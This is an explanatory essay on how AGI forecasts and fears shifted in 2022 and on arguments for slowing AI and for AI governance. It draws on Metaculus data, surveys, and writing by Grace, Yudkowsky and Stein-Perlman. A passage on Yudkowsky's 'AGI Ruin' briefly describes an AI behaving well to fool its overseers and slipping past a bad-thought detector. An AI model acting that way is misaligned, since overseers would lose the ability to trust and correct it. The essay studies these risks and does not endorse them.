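# Slowing AI and AI governance as strategies after the alarm of 2022

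## What changed in AI forecasts and fears during 2022

Slowing AI means acting to delay the arrival of dangerous artificial intelligence. AI governance is broader and covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI, many of them on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Until 2022, most of this community dismissed slowing AI and gave governance less attention than technical research. During 2022, many of them came to expect powerful AI sooner, some came to think disaster was more likely, and by December a few were openly arguing for delay.

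An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. People usually give it as a median year, meaning they think AI is as likely as not to reach that level by then. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Nearly every forecaster defines AGI differently, which explains much of the apparent disagreement. P(doom) is the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and capabilities research is work that makes the systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

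### The models of spring 2022

DeepMind, Google and OpenAI published four AI systems within about six weeks in the spring of 2022. At the end of March DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published Chinchilla, a language model a quarter the size of its predecessor that did better on most tests after training on over four times as much text. In the first week of April Google published PaLM, a far larger language model that could explain jokes and work through arithmetic problems step by step, and OpenAI published DALL-E 2, which drew convincing pictures from written descriptions. In May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. PaLM was evidence against the sceptical view that making models larger would soon stop improving performance, and Gato was weaker evidence against the view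 that each skill would need its own system.

Within days of the PaLM and DALL-E 2 papers, an anonymous LessWrong member urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, to declare an emergency. The post was titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "Fire alarm" refers to an older worry that no single event would ever make it socially acceptable to panic about AGI. Based on that week's papers, including PaLM and DALL-E 2, the post's central estimate was a better than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capability. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought this estimate to a wider audience in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). On 10 April the member retracted the call to action as rash but stood by the probabilities.

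### How far the forecasts moved

The forecast people shared that month came from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who submits one. On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the site's date for the first AGI had dropped six years to 2036, and guessed that the new papers were the cause. A commenter, Greg Colbourn, added that the forecast had been 2032 in August 2020 and had climbed to 2047 by October 2021. So the April date, though it looked alarming, was still four years later than the one from August 2020.

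The forecast also referred to a rather modest kind of AGI. Metaculus had one question on "weak" AGI and one on strong AGI. According to the news site The Decoder, the weak question requires a single system to do things that an ordinary college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong question adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car from its instructions. Leong did not say which question had moved, but another commenter, Ryan Carey, described it as four tasks that AI had almost solved already and that would fall well short of automating all human work. That description fits the weak question, as does The Decoder's figure of October 2042 for that question before its fall.

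The Metaculus median may have fallen partly because new people started forecasting. One commenter counted about 60 new forecasters within a few days, an increase of some 20%, and wondered whether they had reacted to the papers or to the panic about the papers. Another, Basil Halperin, said the number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354 over the month, and pointed out that the median can fall without anybody changing their mind if the newcomers have shorter timelines. If 60 people joined 294 and all of them named earlier dates than anyone already there, the median would move from the 50th percentile of the old forecasts to about the 40th. Opinions on AGI are so spread out that ten percentiles can easily be several years. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would enlarge the effect.

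Newcomers can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2020 Metaculus opened a side question, *When will top forecasters expect the first Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), to be settled by the view of the site's top forecasters on 1 July 2022. The 81 people who answered gave a median guess of May 2035. The top forecasters' date was June 2030, earlier than three quarters of the guesses. This shows that their timelines were short by the summer, but not that they had changed that spring. The blog New Savanna (2022) recorded a Metaculus date of November 2032 on 19 April, so if that was Leong's question, the date had fallen by another four years in a week.

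The link between the papers and the change in the forecast is weaker than it seemed at the time. In a later LessWrong thread, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, readers discussed a plot of the strong-AGI forecast, which drifted later throughout 2021 and then moved sharply earlier. One reader dated the turn to about December 2021, before any of the four models was public. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month. Gato came out in May, so it cannot have caused a drop in April.

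Ajeya Cotra's change of mind is better documented. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. Her working test was a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation training such a system would require, a method called "biological anchors", and then projected when somebody could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her 169-page report of 2020 gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

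In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra 2022). She did so partly because progress had been surprisingly fast, and partly because she now thought training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, might be enough. But she had also lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, so part of the ten-year shift reflects a change in what she was forecasting.

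Chinchilla's effect on her model was more technical, and it isn't clear whether it makes the forecast date earlier or later. The 2020 report assumed that a network with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs training data in proportion to N^0.8. DeepMind's result put the requirement in proportion to N itself, so a network ten times larger would need ten times the data instead of about 6.3 times. Readers who commented on the *Two year update* disagreed about what this implied. One argued that a network much smaller than the brain might reach human performance with enough data, which would make the date earlier. Another worried that the data would run out, since the report's median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points and one estimate put all public text at 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

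Forecasters outside this circle were much calmer. From the summer until 31 October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts debated in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters answered that question, and nine of the experts were AI specialists. Participants who leaned towards later dates argued that generalising across tasks is hard, and their teammates cited DeepMind's multi-task model Gato in response.

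Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had hardly changed either. AI Impacts, a small research group, surveyed them between June and August, late enough for them to have taken in the spring's models. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported a combined forecast that gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median year |
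|---|---|---|
| Metaculus weak question, 31 October 2022 | One system passes a set of graduate-level and game-playing tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus strong question, 31 October 2022 | Harder tests, including robotic assembly | 2040 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | AI with the impact of the industrial revolution | 2040 |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, solves interview-level programming problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2046 |
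| AI Impacts survey, June to August 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | As for the tournament experts | 2060 |

Differences between the rows don't necessarily reflect disagreement, because some of the forecasts define AGI differently. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters about a more demanding AGI, cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely, and the median answer was a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar also points out that the answers are inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI even odds or better by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Still, the tournament experts and superforecasters were fourteen years apart on the same target, a gap that differing definitions can't explain.

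People building AI systems already expected AGI early before 2022. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported, in a passage reprinted by New Savanna, that half of OpenAI's staff bet on AGI within 15 years. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists even odds of AGI by 2030 for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and ten to twenty years for its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. These figures suggest that the safety community's forecasts moved toward those of the laboratories during 2022.

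### How likely a catastrophe seemed

The AI Impacts survey is also the usual source for the claim that AI researchers take extinction seriously. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, a response rate of 17%. It asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%.

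Random subsets of respondents also received one of two new questions. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second was about the probability of the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy reflects noise between two different groups of respondents, or the well-known tendency to find a more detailed story more believable. Only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second, too few to support an estimate much more precise than "5 to 10%".

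On the older question, which had five outcomes, the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as in 2016, but the average had risen from 9% to 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, while a quarter gave it zero. The clearest change was that 69% said society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. One concern is the low response rate, because people who fear AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, later wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer doubts about the method, and attributed some of those doubts to the terse 2022 write-up.

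The gloom that spread through the safety community in 2022 had a different origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, had been warning about AGI for two decades. On 1 April, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Although the title was an April Fools' joke, the pessimism was sincere. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; the right aim is therefore to raise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think of oneself as helping humanity die with more dignity.

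Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, because each step roughly doubles the odds. A person who expects to lose can still see which actions help, and is less tempted to pretend that the chances are good or to gamble on something desperate and unethical. The reply accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument and objects to the third as demotivating.

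In June, Yudkowsky (2022) gave the reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points. He sets a low standard for success, asking only for an AGI that does some hugely useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. But engineers learn by failing, he argues, and they would get no second attempt after failing with an AI able to kill everyone. They must therefore learn on weaker systems and trust that whatever they trained into those will hold in a much stronger one.

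He gives several reasons to expect that it won't. Some failures, above all an AI behaving well in order to fool its overseers, may appear only when the system is capable enough to benefit from them. Training shapes outward behaviour, and nobody had a general way to put a particular goal inside a network or to check that it was there. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards it for bad thoughts that the detector misses. He also thinks that a safe but weak system doesn't help, because somebody else will soon build a dangerous one, so the first safe AGI must also be strong enough to stop the others. He allows that researchers might provoke the late-appearing failures early and study them in the laboratory, but he doubts that they can foresee all the dangerous ones. This doubt is important to his argument, because the first critical try is much less risky if researchers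 can learn enough about strong systems from weak ones.

In the last part of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that the field of AI safety was not making real progress and could not have recognised progress if it had, that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, and that there was no plan.

### The usual strategy until then

People who worried about AI customarily did alignment research, took jobs inside the leading laboratories or in groups close to them, stayed on good terms with the people in charge, and refrained from calling on anyone to stop. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. This approach made sense if one assumed that somebody would build AGI regardless. The outcome would then depend on whether a method of alignment existed in time and whether the builders would listen to those who understood it. Yudkowsky scorned the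 research but shared the assumption that restraint among the big developers would only gain time.

Even after the first alarm, some people still favored research over public warnings. Leong concluded from the six-year drop that people should speed up alignment work. One person who replied to the fire-alarm post was in regular contact with EA's leaders and also found the week's progress upsetting, but feared that if the movement turned to sounding alarms, "nothing real would happen, we'd spend our chips". MIRI continued to put research first for a while, and did not announce until January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority.

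Even the main forecasts did not account for deliberate delay. The AI Impacts figure of 2059 is conditional on science continuing without major disruption, and Cotra's 2020 report left out external events that might halt AI research. A commenter on the *Two year update* objected that all such timelines would look bad in hindsight if regulation delayed AI by, say, twenty years. The commenter thought governments could do this because advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories that are easy to monitor.

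## What "slowing down AI" meant

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay urging people who expect AI to destroy the world to consider slowing its development. Grace runs AI Impacts, which is based at MIRI but operates largely independently, and had led that summer's survey of machine-learning researchers. She was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. She had recently published a long list of possible holes in the argument that AI threatens human survival, and in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalled that her last rough estimate of the chance of the world being destroyed was about 19%.

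### A modest thesis

Grace was writing for people who were already afraid of AI. In *Katja Grace*, an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the essay, peterhartree (2022) quotes her summary from Twitter that people should think more about slowing AI "if they believe it's going to destroy the world soon". She objected to the safety community's sense of what is too ambitious. Its members had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, she writes. When that proved hard, they still dismissed the alternative of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a great many people. Her firmest view is that people should judge both kinds of plan by the same standard of ambition.

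Grace is much less sure that anyone should slow AI. She thinks the first guess, before any analysis, should be "a strong 'probably'", and that people should think for a while before they dismiss the whole range of options. After going through the objections, she tentatively guesses that some near-term intervention would be good, but says she could go either way. So a reader could accept nearly everything in *Let's think about slowing down AI* and still oppose slowing AI. Sharmake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, took roughly this position. He or she agreed with Grace's specific arguments but slightly opposed a slowdown, and thought the forum was right to feature the post.

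Grace acknowledged that many people already tried not to speed AI up, that some wrote about shifting effort between safer and riskier technologies, and that others planned for developers to coordinate on caution later, for example when deploying a powerful system. But she thought work on slowing AI now, under that name, was missing. She suspected that people winced at the phrase and considered the idea only in other forms. She allowed that this might be unfair, and that people in Washington or in other parts of the Berkeley scene might have been having different conversations.

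### Three ways to slow dangerous AI

Grace counts any of three things as slowing down dangerous AI. She doesn't name them, but "general slowdown", "redirection" and "conditional halt" will do:

- A general slowdown reduces the speed of AI progress as a whole, as a fall in funding for AI would.
- Redirection shifts effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes to other work. This would happen if widespread worry about very large models sent people and money to other projects.
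- A conditional halt stops a category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible. AI researchers might agree, for instance, that certain systems pose catastrophic risks and that nobody should develop them until they no longer do.

Producing evidence of safety takes time, and Grace deliberately counts that delay as slowing AI, even though the people who demand the evidence may not care about speed.

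Merely not speeding AI up doesn't clearly fit these definitions. A programmer who decides against working in AI leaves the field a little slower than if they had joined, but no slower than if they had never considered it. Grace puts "Don't actively forward AI progress" first on her list of ways to slow AI, but elsewhere she treats it as the popular alternative to slowing. Abstaining is probably a borderline case, since most of what she wants people to consider would change what others do.

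Differential development means favouring safer or protective technologies over more dangerous ones, whether or not total progress slows. Grace treats it as much the same as redirection, but the two differ when the effort is new rather than moved from elsewhere. In a field with 80 people making AI more capable and 20 making it safer, a donor who pays for 20 additional safety researchers improves the balance without delaying dangerous AI. If 20 people instead move from capabilities research to safety research, the balance also improves, but dangerous AI arrives later.

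A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, unlike a conditional halt, which lasts until somebody has good evidence that the work is safe. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in the largest AI training runs. Grace signed it, but on Hear This Idea she described a worry that such a pause might not affect the underlying progress. If falling hardware costs are the main driver of AI progress, developers who skip a model can build a still larger one when the pause ends. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. Whether a fixed pause slows AI overall therefore depends on how much lost ground developers make up afterwards.

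A permanent ban has no condition that would end it. Grace accepts that a conditional halt could last for ever if a kind of system were intrinsically unsafe. Otherwise she expects delays to end, and she found the fear that AI research would never restart so strange that she didn't try to rebut it. How long a halt lasts depends largely on what counts as "strong confidence", which she doesn't define, and on who judges it. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody could check which goals training had put inside a network, no developer could meet the condition, and a conditional halt on the strongest systems would work as a ban until the science improved.

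### Who would act, and how

Grace thinks people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement. She lists eleven more mundane possibilities. The last is to talk to people in a position to act, or to help them, so the list includes an option for readers with no power over AI.

Researchers can decline to devote their careers to advancing AI and can try to persuade colleagues to do the same. Those who think their own work might kill everyone could organise and collectively refuse to do it. They could also agree in advance on precautions for well-defined future situations, such as adding extra vetting, altering experiments or stopping a whole line of inquiry. Grace models this on the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists set rules for early genetic engineering.

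A scientific journal could also check a result, announce only that it exists, record who found it first, and pay scientists for taking part. The physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, although Grace isn't sure the payments ever happened.

Laboratories could adopt precautions jointly and publish less of the research that helps their rivals. Funders could stop paying for work that advances AI, and could move money from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them. Grace sums up this shift as "theory before scaling". Chip makers could choose their customers more carefully, governments could restrict the production and trade of computing hardware, and anyone rich enough could buy up computing power.

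Grace thinks the public can help mostly by disapproving of AI progress, because broad condemnation would influence which jobs people take, what laboratories permit and which laws legislatures pass. To encourage this disapproval, she suggests convincing demonstrations of the risk, opinion pieces, television appearances, science fiction, and help for people who are already worried. Activists could also press researchers and companies that don't share their fears through negotiation, payments or public criticism.

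Most of these actions match one of Grace's senses. Cutting the chip supply is a general slowdown, "theory before scaling" is redirection, and Asilomar-style rules can impose a conditional halt. Publicity is harder to place because it delays nothing by itself, and its effect depends on what an alarmed public then demands.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a laboratory postpones a model's release because the model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful. This is not a clear case of a conditional halt, because Grace's definition concerns a category of work and the laboratory has held back only a product. If it keeps training the successor, dangerous AI may arrive no later than it would have otherwise. A policy under which a failed test also stops further training fits the definition much more clearly.

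In the comments under peterhartree's post, Seo Sanghyeon thought that holding back deployment would slow progress anyway, by reducing funding. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted it. He replied that cheaper computing had been an important driver of AI progress, and that it came mostly from general advances in chips, video games and less powerful AI products. Investment in staff and algorithms also depended only partly on selling the strongest models, as Google's support for DeepMind suggested. Brundage allowed that this might change as data centres supplied more of the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They now supply most of it, so Seo's argument is stronger today than in 2022. Grace told Hear This Idea that slowing releases differs from slowing the start of training runs, and that delaying AI's consequences without slowing its improvement could make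 matters worse.

Grace's own list includes a laboratory ceasing to publish its methods. Rivals must then rediscover those methods, which slows progress across the field, though the laboratory itself need not slow down. This counts as a general slowdown even if the laboratory's only motive is profit. The effect may be small, since developers also learn from leaks and from one another's products. If the laboratory also keeps its safety methods secret, it delays safety work too.

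In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely for military reasons. Grace lists limits on trade in computing hardware as a way to slow AI, but whether these restrictions count as slowing AI depends on where the chips go. If the world ends up with less computing power for AI, development slows generally. If American companies buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, only China slows. American developers were ahead at the time, so the restrictions might not delay the first dangerous AI, and might even hasten it.

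The officials who wrote those rules were not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and Grace is ambiguous about whether their intent matters. She writes at one point of actions aimed at slowness or safety. Later she points out that ill-informed regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and she treats this as good news for anyone who wants AI to slow. Her three senses are best read as descriptions of effects. Intentions still help predict what an actor will do next. A government that limits chip sales for military advantage has good reason to speed up its own AI, unlike one that fears AI itself.

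When a safety researcher declines a job at an AI laboratory, the effect on the pace of AI depends on how their work would have differed from that of whoever takes the job instead. The refusal might slow AI slightly, because alignment research can make products better, or it might speed it up, because the researcher might have argued for caution from inside. If the researcher does the same safety research elsewhere, this isn't redirection, because no effort has moved from riskier work to safer work.

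The researcher's reasons matter more in practice than the government's do in the chip case, because a refusal can influence other people. Somebody who says publicly that the laboratory's work is too dangerous may put off other candidates, while somebody who declines over the salary affects only one post. If hundreds refused to work until the laboratory met stated safety conditions, and it couldn't replace them, they would have imposed a conditional halt.

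### Whether one name can cover all this

The day after the essay appeared, Brundage commented that he agreed with many of its points but thought the title didn't fit the content. He saw reducing investment in computing, moving people into safety work, deploying models more cautiously, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm as very different activities, many of them already under way. He would have kept the phrase "slowing down AI" for slower improvement in AI's peak capabilities, its average capabilities or both, regardless of deployment. He agreed that few people were working on this, but he thought many of Grace's arguments really answered doubts about whether AI policy of any kind was feasible or worthwhile.

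Brundage's definition is closer to being measurable, but it doesn't account for danger. A collapse in medical-imaging research would slow the average, though few people consider medical imaging an existential risk. The peak and the average can also move differently. A limit on the largest models would hold down the peak while smaller developers caught up and raised the average.

His complaint is a bigger problem for Grace's claim that people had neglected the option. If agreeing on best practices counts as slowing AI, many people were already doing so. If only reducing the speed of AI progress counts, people had neglected it, but several items no longer belong on her list. Grace had partly allowed for this by acknowledging that some versions received serious attention under other names. Her remaining claim is that people had neglected open and active efforts to slow AI now, which Brundage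 didn't dispute.

Grace grouped so much together because people were dismissing the whole group at once. She needs only one item worth thinking about to answer somebody who says that none are, and a varied list makes it less likely that every item fails. She gave another reason in the Hear This Idea interview, where she guessed that informing many well-meaning people, who can each see opportunities that she can't, is often better than working out in detail what should happen. Some readers found the variety useful too. Lizka, who picked the essay as a featured post on the Effective Altruism Forum, singled out the list as something more people should read.

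But an argument for one item doesn't support the others, and the objections also apply to some items more than others. Sharmake's comment quotes Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, who feared that slowing AI would build up an overhang and would mainly hold back the companies that care about safety. Both objections apply to a limit on training runs, but neither has much force against a donor who moves a grant from scaling to theory. Grace's category was a good way to reopen a discussion that people had closed too early, but it's too broad for choosing what to do.

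Zach Stein-Perlman reached a similar view in work that Grace's AI Impacts supported. In *Slowing AI* (2023), the introduction to a series of posts, he writes that the phrase "slowing AI" is often a poor description of the true goal, which includes gaining time at the right moment and slowing risky kinds of AI in particular. He then drew finer distinctions in *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), which centers on "critical systems", meaning those that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned or could decisively prevent one if aligned. He asks how a proposal would affect four variables: the time until someone deploys critical systems; the length of "crunch time", when such systems are near but not yet in use; how careful the labs building them are; and how inclined developers are to coordinate instead of racing.

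| What slows, and when | Stein-Perlman's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI, uniformly | Great | More time overall and more of it near the end |
| One careful leading laboratory, now | Bad | It falls behind and no longer affects how others build critical systems |
| All leading laboratories together, now | Bad | They use up their lead and can't afford to slow later |
| All leading laboratories together, in crunch time | Great | They gain time when it is most useful |
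| All countries, under a strong and verified treaty | Great | It stops unsafe work everywhere, unless the treaty collapses |
| The United States, under strong regulation | Good | It stops unsafe work there, though laboratories abroad may eventually overtake |
| The United States, under a moratorium now | Bad | After a short one progress speeds up; during a long one others overtake |

A slowdown by the leading laboratories is general in Grace's terms whether it happens now or in crunch time, but Stein-Perlman gives opposite verdicts on the two because of the timing. Grace's senses distinguish what kind of work slows, while Stein-Perlman also considers when it slows and whose work it is. A single policy can combine more than one of Grace's senses. Stein-Perlman's "strong US regulation", for example, might cap the computation that any training run may use, which is a general limit on speed,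 and also stop runs that fail an evaluation until the laboratory can ensure the model is safe, which is a conditional halt.

Stein-Perlman's verdicts rest on guesses that other people disputed. He assumes that the leading laboratories are unusually careful, and that researchers will recognise crunch time about a year ahead from models with nearly dangerous capabilities. One commenter asked for criteria that would identify it. Another, Greg Colbourn, thought that crunch time was already under way, especially since OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. In that case, slowing now and slowing in crunch time would be the same thing. David Manheim objected that the scenarios describe end states but leave out the negotiations needed to reach them, which largely determine what those end states look like. Stein-Perlman agreed that end states weren't enough, but thought that comparing them was a necessary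 first step.

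## Do short timelines and high risk support slowing AI?

Many people who came round to slowing AI in 2022 started from two beliefs, that powerful AI was close and that it would probably go badly. Delay can seem to follow from these at once. It doesn't, because the case also depends on what extra time would achieve and what it would cost. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI that could cause a catastrophe is near.
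2. At the present pace, researchers will not have solved alignment when it arrives.
3. Delay would raise the chance that they solve it first.
4. People can get that delay at an acceptable cost.
5. So some of the effort spent on AI risk should go to delay.

The conclusion is only that slowing AI deserves some effort, much as Grace argued, so a person can accept it and still spend most of their time on alignment research. Short timelines support the claim that dangerous AI is near, and a high p(doom) usually reflects a belief that alignment will come too late. Neither is evidence that delay would help, or that anyone could achieve it without giving up much.

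*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for restraint is quite strong in principle, even after accounting for what people lose by waiting longer for the benefits of safe AI. It says the hard questions are whether particular kinds of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

### What extra time has to achieve

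Suppose dangerous AI is T years away and researchers need N years to solve alignment, so they succeed if N ≤ T. If alignment research continues at its usual speed during a delay of d years, the delay changes the result only if T < N ≤ T + d, meaning that the solution would otherwise have come too late by no more than d years. P(doom) depends on how likely N is to exceed T, while the benefit of delay depends on how likely N is to exceed T by no more than d years.

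If two people in 2022 both expected dangerous AI in 2030, but one thought alignment would take ten years and the other thought fifty, both would expect a catastrophe. A two-year delay would prevent it only on the first person's view.

Most people are less sure than that. Someone might think N is equally likely to be any value from zero to fifty years. If they expect AI in 2040, eighteen years away, they should see a 64% chance that alignment comes too late. If they then change their forecast to 2030, that chance rises to 84%. But the chance that a two-year delay would make the difference is 4% in both cases, because the delay covers two of the fifty years either way. The shorter timeline raises their estimate of the risk without giving them more reason to think a two-year delay would help.

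P(doom) also matters because it limits how much a delay can reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can expect a delay of any length to reduce it by at most five percentage points. If delay works, someone who puts the risk at 84% should be willing to give up more for it.

People also disagree about how long a delay would have to be. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says early AI safety people made a clear mistake by neglecting the possibility that alignment might not be solvable in the time available without a long pause. Dai thinks some of the other risks from AI probably require a pause of several decades. If that's right, a two-year delay is worth very little compared with a thirty-year one, which is worth a great deal. An argument for slowing AI that doesn't specify a length fails to distinguish between the two.

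### Less time to arrange a delay

Short timelines also make delay harder to achieve, because laws, treaties and changes in public opinion take time and so use up part of the same T. For example, a campaign beginning in 2022 might need ten years to produce a law that really restrains developers. That law would come into force eight years early if dangerous AI is due in 2040, but two years late if it is due in 2030. Anyone who moves their forecast from 2040 to 2030 should therefore become less hopeful about most policy and more worried about alignment.

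Ten years may even be optimistic. In a 2023 discussion, *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, one participant said it wouldn't be shocking if burdensome regulation delayed AI by accident. But they weren't very hopeful, because regulatory bodies tend to need decades, and sometimes one or two disasters, to do such things.

The deadline for action can also fall well before the event that people are forecasting. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* compares this to climate change, where the worst effects come long after the last chance to prevent them. The point of no return is what matters for planning, though it may not be a single day, because people might lose their influence gradually over several years. For instance, a rule against training a certain kind of model is of little use once somebody has trained one and copies have spread.

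People with short timelines have a reason to prefer measures that can happen quickly. A few laboratories could agree on a precaution within months, while a treaty would take years. But quick measures aren't necessarily good. A slowdown by the leading laboratories alone is one of the fastest to arrange, and Stein-Perlman thought it would do harm if it came too early.

Some campaigners for a pause would rather leave forecasts out of the argument. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that people who change their strategy whenever a new model comes out are tying their plans too closely to the current trend. It says they should choose something that works on many timelines, such as the pause that the campaign group PauseAI demands, and spend less time discussing dates and more time talking to their elected representatives. One commenter partly agreed, saying that people plan too much around one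 median year when they should plan around the whole spread of possible dates. For example, Cotra's median in August 2022 was 2040, but she gave a 35% chance to 2036 or earlier, so even on her forecast it would have been unwise to wait until the late 2030s to act.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

Very high p(doom) can make slowing AI seem only to postpone disaster. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that the leading developers can't just decide not to build AGI, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that about two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. As chips and algorithms improve, increasingly weak groups gain the same ability. If all the large developers hold back together, they delay the deadline but don't remove it.

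He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. His argument is therefore against voluntary restraint by a handful of companies, and it leaves open whether a much stronger measure would work. In March 2023 he called for such a measure himself in *Time* magazine, proposing an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

Grace had heard a blunter form of the objection, that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". She suspected it came from a bad habit: people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. If nobody can stall AI for ever, they count the delay as no time at all, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they count it as worthless. She argued that one has to ask how large these effects are. She called her diagnosis a weak guess and possibly unfair.

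It is a good answer to somebody who has never estimated the delay, but Yudkowsky had estimated it at about two years. He and a more hopeful reader would disagree about how much of N those two years would cover. Someone who spreads their estimate of N evenly over fifty years gives the two years a 4% chance of being decisive, which is small but easily worth some effort when the alternative is extinction. Yudkowsky thought the field was making no real progress, so he would have expected almost nothing from two more years unless he also expected the research to improve.

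Delay also has a benefit that doesn't depend on alignment: if everyone is going to die, it is better that they die later. Grace mentions that people who expect advanced AI to bring very long lives may resist delay because they fear dying just before it arrives. That possible loss is a serious consideration for someone who puts p(doom) at 10%, but hardly matters to someone who puts it at 99%, because on that view nearly every year of delay gives billions of people a year they would otherwise not have had. The people most likely to dismiss delay as pointless therefore also have the least to lose from it.

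### The first people to argue for delay

Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post led some readers to ask why they should keep working on alignment. In April 2022, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* asked how high the chance of failure would have to be before it made sense to recommend other work. It suggested that MIRI might reasonably stick to what it did best, but could have told everyone else to try something different. One possible way out in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was governance that might gain time and weaken arms races.

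The most direct argument came the same month from lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong member, in a post titled "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". Its model was Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. As lc describes it, Israel has built missile defences but doubts they would be enough, so it also seeks delay by getting allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and trying to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. In lc's account, Israeli strategists would not be swayed by hearing that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because that isn't certain, it may not happen in their lifetimes, and every day without an Iranian bomb is a gain.

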